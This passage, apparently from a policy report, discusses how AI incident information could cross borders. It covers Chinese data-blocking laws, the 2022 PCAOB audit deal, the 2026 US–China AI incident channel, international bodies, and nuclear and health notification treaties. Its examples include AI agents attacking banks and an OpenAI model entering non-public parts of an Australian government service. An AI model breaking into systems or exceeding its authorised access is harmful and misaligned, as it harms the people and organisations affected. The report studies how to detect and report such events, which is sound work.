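| The attacker's name, IP address and payment details | Yes, on the safer reading | Article 36 and Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 |
| An unpublished flaw in another company's product | No clear approval route; tell the maker instead | 2021 vulnerability rules |
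| Unpublished model weights | Yes, and possibly an export licence | Article 36 and export controls |

Removing names from the logs would take them outside Article 41 if nobody could identify the people again, but Article 36 would still apply because it covers all kinds of data.

If the developer learns of the break-in on Monday morning, it can send the AI Office a short notice with the information in the first three rows. On the same day it can secure the logs, apply for approval and tell the AI Office that it has done so. To lower the risk further, it could publish the same notice on its website and send the AI Office a link. The German company can hand over its own records without asking anyone in China.

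A developer faces conflicting demands when the AI Office asks for its logs and China refuses to let it share them. Mei (2026), in *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, explains that a company active in the EU market can't, in principle, use another country's law to excuse breaking EU rules. The developer would risk a large fine in Europe if it withheld the logs, or a smaller fine and possibly the loss of its business licence in China if it handed them over. A company with its staff, servers and most of its customers in China would almost certainly obey the Chinese authorities.

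The blocking provisions therefore give a company good reason to withhold logs until the Chinese authorities approve, but little reason not to report the break-in itself.

### How the United States got access to Chinese audit papers

China and the United States have settled one conflict of this kind. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. For more than a decade, it couldn't properly inspect auditors in China because Chinese authorities refused access, as Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022) recounts.

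Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law on 18 December 2020. If the PCAOB couldn't inspect a company's auditor for three years in a row, American exchanges would have to stop trading the company's shares.

On 26 August 2022 the US audit regulator, the PCAOB (2022), signed an agreement with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and China's Ministry of Finance. Vedder Price's *PCAOB Issues New HFCA Act Determination Report* states that the PCAOB alone would choose which firms to inspect, and that it could see complete audit papers and question the auditors directly. But the CSRC said that the papers would pass through Chinese regulators and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. The two accounts let each government say it had kept to its own law.

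PCAOB staff then tested the agreement in Hong Kong from September to November 2022, and on 15 December the board found that it had complete access for the first time. This reset the three-year clock. The chair of the US securities regulator warned that access would have to continue in 2023 and beyond, according to CCH.

The threat of delisting was probably decisive. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) credits the law with giving the board its leverage, and Chinese companies had much American capital to lose. The negotiations were also narrow, covering a known set of papers held by a limited number of accounting firms, with one regulator on the American side. Some of the most sensitive companies had already chosen to leave, as five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, had announced two weeks before the agreement that they would delist from New York.

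The Data Security Law was already in force by then, so Article 36 doesn't rule out regular access for a foreign regulator if the Chinese authorities agree.

Foreign regulators have no comparable leverage over Chinese AI developers. No American law shuts a developer out of the US market for refusing to explain an incident. The EU can order a model off its market, but a developer that gives its weights away may have little European revenue to lose. Incident details can also be more urgent than audit papers. Inspectors can wait weeks for papers about a year that has already ended, but after a break-in by an AI agent, other companies at risk may need the details the same day.

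## Which agreements between governments could carry incident reports across the border?

A developer that isn't allowed to send its logs to a foreign authority can still report an incident to its own government, which can then inform another government. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they haven't published rules for using it, and it doesn't include third countries such as Germany. China also belongs to several international bodies that discuss AI or computer security, but none is known to require a government or developer to report an AI incident to another country.

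### How the US–China channel came about

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That November, their presidents affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that the talks then stalled and the second Trump administration never put the planned second round on the agenda.

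The American position on AI safety changed in spring 2026. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House director for China, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that senior officials had mocked AI safety until Anthropic began briefing them on what its Mythos model could do. China was reluctant when the Biden administration first raised the subject, but came to see little downside in discussing it.

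At the Beijing summit of 13 to 15 May 2026, the US and Chinese presidents agreed to launch talks between their governments. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Incident B, in which an AI agent breaks into a German company, could well involve such an actor. But such a protocol is hard to reconcile with open weights, which anyone can download.

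On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, under which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented it as a line of communication, not a treaty. The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing has long wanted to reopen that issue. Nikkei had reported that the Americans also planned to ask AI companies in both countries to share information about threats.

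China had not publicly answered the proposal when Xi Jinping arrived in Washington that week. As the summit ended on 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the meeting had produced no formal AI agreement. The White House published its summary late that night.

### What the two governments published

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both governments' announcements. In a fact sheet, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". In a short list of outcomes, the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for "AI incidents".

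"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House used the term for AI in general. The White House therefore probably didn't intend the literal meaning, which would cover only the most powerful systems and leave out many of the cheaper models that criminals use. But the Chinese text doesn't use the term, so the two governments haven't published a common name for what the channel covers.

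| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| Who is at each end? | No named office; Bessent and He Lifeng led the September talks |
| What triggers a message? | The US proposed national security events; the final texts set no threshold |
| What must a message contain? | Nothing published |
| Must companies supply information? | No such duty in either text |
| Must the other side reply, act or keep the message secret? | Nothing published |
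| Has either government used it? | No public report of a message |

Bessent gave a little more detail in a speech on 10 November. Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that he described a way for each government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. China's public summary didn't mention testing. A week after the speech, it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

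The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The two governments could still agree on an alert line, which wouldn't restrict any company, but Trump's opposition makes it less likely that American companies would be required to supply the information.

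A quarrel over tariffs might interrupt incident alerts if they went through the officials who handle trade talks. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said in September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The September summit extended the tariff truce by only two months, to about 10 January 2027.

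The two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026)). An AI agent that entered a military network might therefore fall under both arrangements, and there is no published rule on which line to use.

### What earlier crisis lines could and couldn't do

Supporters of the AI channel often cite the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. They are staffed around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, treats them as a usable model if the new channel avoids their limitations.

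Setting up a communications centre doesn't by itself oblige governments to report anything. Arms control treaties required most of the messages, such as notices of missile launches. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it stopped sending most of the treaty's notifications, although the centres stayed open. The AI channel so far has no list of required messages.

The American and Russian centres also have some experience with computer attacks. In 2013 the two countries agreed to use the link for questions about cyber incidents and to have their computer emergency teams exchange technical details. In October 2016 the link let the Obama administration quickly warn Moscow about interference in the American election, although Washington couldn't make Moscow admit anything.

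China and the United States tried a similar arrangement in September 2015, when Presidents Xi and Obama promised timely responses to requests for help with malicious cyber activity and agreed to set up a hotline for problems with those requests. The promise covered ordinary cybercrime, so on paper it was broader than an alert about national security events. The talks that supported it lapsed after 2017. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

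These cases support the low expectations Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment expressed in ChinaTalk before the May summit. He doubted that either government would call the other as soon as something went wrong, and preferred regular technical talks about how to test models for dangerous abilities. Such talks carry a risk, because learning how to test for an ability can help a developer build it. Sheehan thinks high-level information about test methods is safe enough to share, and that better testing in China would also benefit the United States.

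Regular talks could also make an alert line work better, because an official who has discussed test methods with a counterpart for a year will know whom to call and may find the answer easier to understand.

### International bodies with and without China

A multilateral body could reach Germany and South Korea as well as Washington. These are the main candidates:

| Body or agreement | Is China a member? | Does it cover incidents? | Does it bind companies? | Can anyone verify? |
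|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Yes, through the UN | As a subject of study or discussion | No | No power to inspect |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Yes | Not among its announced aims | No known duty | No known power |
| OECD incident-reporting framework | No | Yes | No | No inspection; its monitor uses news reports |
| G7 reporting process | No | Companies describe their procedures | No | No audit |
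| Network of AI safety institutes | No | Mainly testing | No | Members can test models they have access to |
| Council of Europe convention | No | Indirectly, through exchange of information | Only through national law | States review each other's reports |
| Computer emergency teams | Yes | Security incidents | No | Teams can check technical evidence |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed; China is in the G20 | Proposed | Unclear | Proposed independent checks |

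The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on non-military AI in an annual report. They could identify a pattern across hundreds of published incidents, but a government would have no reason to call them during an attack. Governments and other groups discuss AI policy in the Global Dialogue. A future session could recommend a common reporting form but couldn't compel anyone to use it.

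The World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative with a planned headquarters in Shanghai, had 29 signatories in July 2026. When China proposed it a year earlier, its announced aims were to help countries develop AI and to bring their rules and technical standards closer together. As a founder, China could add incident notices to this organisation's work more easily than to a Western body's. But notices sent only to members would not reach many countries whose companies use Chinese models.

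The bodies with the most detailed work on incidents are mainly Western. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Its 2025 reporting framework has 29 criteria for describing an incident. Incident B would fit the definition if the break-in caused harm of a listed kind, such as damage to property. China could use the same criteria without joining the OECD, much as it endorsed the G20's AI principles in 2019, which drew on the OECD's.

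Under the G7's process, companies voluntarily publish answers to a questionnaire about how they manage risks, including how they handle incidents. Developers outside the G7 can take part, so DeepSeek could too. A customer would then learn whether DeepSeek has an incident procedure, but wouldn't receive a notice each time the company used it.

In November 2024, nine countries and the EU founded a network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has run joint tests of models. After an incident involving open weights, its members could download the model and try to reproduce the failure. With a service from China, they could test only what the API allows, and they would have no access to the attacker's records.

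Countries outside Europe can join the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, but China has not. Parties to the convention exchange information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention sets no deadline for reporting an incident and lets each state decide how to deal with private companies.

Computer emergency teams come closest to providing a working channel. China's CNCERT and Germany's CERT-Bund both belong to FIRST, a worldwide association of such teams. CNCERT and its South Korean counterpart also belong to APCERT, a regional association. The teams exchange details such as the address of a malicious server or signs that a network has been attacked, and ask each other to stop attacks from their territory. They don't normally ask which AI model was used to write the attack, but they could add that question without a new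 treaty. Cooperation is voluntary, and CNCERT would not be exempt from China's limits on stored data and unpublished software flaws.

Britain's proposal is the most ambitious. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would include disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and human oversight. The G20 includes China, the United States, South Korea, Germany and the EU, so a G20 agreement could cover all the governments in the cases discussed here. But the G20 works by consensus and normally produces political statements, not treaties, and Trump's opposition to global rules makes a binding agreement unlikely for now.

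### The duty to report a nuclear accident

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, after the Soviet Union failed to promptly warn other countries that a reactor had exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after radiation alarms had gone off that day at the Forsmark power station in Sweden. China and the United States are both parties to the convention.

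A state must report an accident at a nuclear facility, or in a related activity such as transporting nuclear fuel, if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. It must immediately tell the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what happened, when and where. It must then supply further details, including the cause and how the accident may develop. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

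The duty to warn depends on who may be harmed. A similar rule for AI would require China to warn Germany about Incident B, even if the two governments had no special relationship.

The convention doesn't guarantee that a state will admit an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive isotope, ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no state gave notice under the convention. The monitoring data showed that there had been a release, but scientists couldn't establish its cause without help from whoever was responsible.

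### The 24-hour notice for disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind China and nearly every other country. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the current version in 2005, after the SARS epidemic, which China had been slow to disclose. A state must assess an urgent health event within 48 hours. If the event may be an international emergency, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment.

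A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notice. For most others, officials ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two "yes" answers are enough, so officials don't have to be certain about the cause before they report. This would be useful for AI incidents too.

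The WHO can collect reports from other sources without waiting for the government, and ask the state to verify them. The state then has 24 hours to give at least a first reply. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the WHO's office in China found a statement about pneumonia cases on a Wuhan health authority's website on 31 December 2019. The WHO asked for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, which was late. Without the right to use other sources, the WHO might have waited longer to ask.

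The Regulations do little to protect people who warn of an outbreak. Also on 3 January 2020, Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease. States that report promptly can suffer as well. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The Regulations limit unnecessary travel and trade restrictions, but the WHO can't stop a government from imposing them.

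### What a similar system for AI would need

The nuclear and health systems depend on a shared definition, a contact point in each country, some protection for those who report, and ways to detect an event that a government hasn't disclosed. The AI channel has made little visible progress on any of them:

| Requirement | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
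| Shared definition | A release that may affect safety across a border | Four questions and a short list of diseases | None published |
| National contact point | Available around the clock | Available around the clock | None named |
| Protection for those who report | States can supply details in confidence | Limits on excessive travel and trade restrictions | None published |
| Independent detection | Radiation monitors | Laboratories, doctors, media and other states | None in the agreement |

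The definition of a reportable incident may be the hardest part to agree on. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that China and the United States lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants a notice. AI incidents have no measurement equivalent to a radiation reading, and governments disagree about which kinds of output are harmful. China might want to report politically sensitive content, while the United States might report only threats to security.

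The health questions avoid part of this problem because they deal mainly with consequences. An AI version could ask whether the harm is serious, whether the behaviour is unexpected, whether people in other countries are at risk, and whether the incident may lead to restrictions on the model. In Incident B, the answer to the third question is clearly yes, because the attacker could use the same agent against companies in other countries. The answer to the second is no, because break-ins by AI agents were no longer unexpected by late 2026. China would therefore have to report if the damage to the German company was serious, or if a foreign government was likely to restrict the model as a result.

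Each government would also need an office that receives information from developers. In China, the CAC receives reports of network failures, but MOFCOM runs the trade talks that include AI. An alert could be delayed if the CAC had to pass it through another ministry. In the United States, developers have no general duty to report AI incidents to any federal office.

The sender of an incident report needs protection because the information could be used against them. A Chinese official who told Washington about a dangerous failure in a DeepSeek model would give members of Congress who want to restrict Chinese models another argument. The two governments could agree not to use an alert by itself as grounds for sanctions, while keeping the right to stop an immediate danger. They would also have to protect the engineer or company that supplied the information. China's domestic rules already allow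 leniency for companies that report network incidents on time.

Outsiders can already detect some AI incidents. When AI agents attacked South Korean banks, CrowdStrike identified the DeepSeek model without waiting for the developer, a role similar to that of the Swedish radiation monitors. A failure inside a closed API is much harder to detect from outside, particularly if it hasn't yet harmed anyone.

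### Alerts between governments or reports from companies?

The best argument for a narrow channel is that a government may have very little time to decide whether an AI incident is an attack. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts whose discussions help inform official talks. They say that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, either government might have only minutes to judge whether the other was responsible. Their proposals include setting up a hotline, keeping AI away from nuclear systems, and requiring human control over serious cyberattacks (The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*).

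A public report would be of little use in those minutes. Officials would also have to word it for a public audience, whereas in a private message they could simply say that they had lost control of a system and hadn't ordered the attack. The recipient might not believe them, but it could check the message against its own evidence, and a government that had sent honest alerts before would be more credible.

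A government channel also avoids some of the problems with China's blocking provisions, which allow for agreements between governments. An agreement could specify in advance which details the Chinese authorities would release after an incident and how quickly. The 2022 agreement on audit papers shows that China can approve regular access when it sees a benefit.

The main weakness is that governments can pass on only what they know. The Hangzhou developer probably has no duty to report Incident B to anyone in China, so the Chinese government might have nothing to send, even over a perfectly reliable hotline.

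Secrecy is another problem, because those who need to close a security hole are often private firms in third countries. If Beijing told only Washington about a flaw in a widely used model, a hospital in Spain that ran the model would remain exposed. Intelligence agencies in both countries might also prefer to use a flaw before anyone repairs it.

Reports from developers to regulators and customers would help with many more incidents, because an incident wouldn't have to meet a national security threshold to be reported. Customers could also act on a warning the same day. Regulators could later publish anonymised summaries, as California plans to do from 2027, so other developers could learn from the failures.

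Such reports might teach attackers what works, but developers can reduce that risk by telling affected customers privately and publishing the details after fixing the problem. There is also a real risk that companies would hide anything embarrassing. Governments do this too, and companies at least have customers, competitors and security researchers who may expose them.

Company reporting should come first because it would supply the information that a hotline needs. Governments could then exchange a few carefully chosen alerts. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. The time of an attack, the model's name and the type of failure would be a reasonable start, and a Chinese company can probably disclose those facts without approval.

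### Incident B and the US–China channel

Suppose the German company tells the Hangzhou developer about the break-in. The US–China channel would help only if the developer then chose to tell the Chinese government and Chinese officials considered the incident serious enough for an alert. Under the threshold the United States proposed, a break-in at one ordinary company almost certainly wouldn't qualify. An attack that shut down part of the German electricity grid might, although neither government has said whether harm to a third country counts.

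If the Chinese government did send an alert, it would go to the US government. American officials could pass it to the German government, and might well do so for an ally, but the published texts don't require them to. They could also decide that the message was too sensitive to share.

If China and the United States had to tell each other about serious incidents involving their own models, the country affected could still be left uninformed. The attacks on South Korean banks involved both Chinese and American models. Under such an agreement, China could have told the United States about DeepSeek, and the United States could have told China about Grok, without either telling South Korea. Similarly, Australia was the country that most needed to know when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics in June 2026.

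Germany would do better to use the emergency teams. On Monday afternoon, CERT-Bund could send CNCERT the times of the attack and the addresses involved, and ask it to contact the developer. The developer could close the attacker's account that day without sending any logs abroad. But CNCERT could decline or not answer, and the German police would still need another way to identify the attacker.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime may eventually provide that route. China and the EU signed it in October 2025, but it takes effect only 90 days after the 40th ratification and binds only the countries that join. It requires each member to have a contact point available at all hours, and lets one country ask another to preserve electronic data while the requesting country prepares a formal request. If both Germany and China were bound by it, the German police could ask China to have the developer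 keep its API logs. Chinese authorities would still decide whether to hand them over, but the logs would be less likely to disappear in the meantime.
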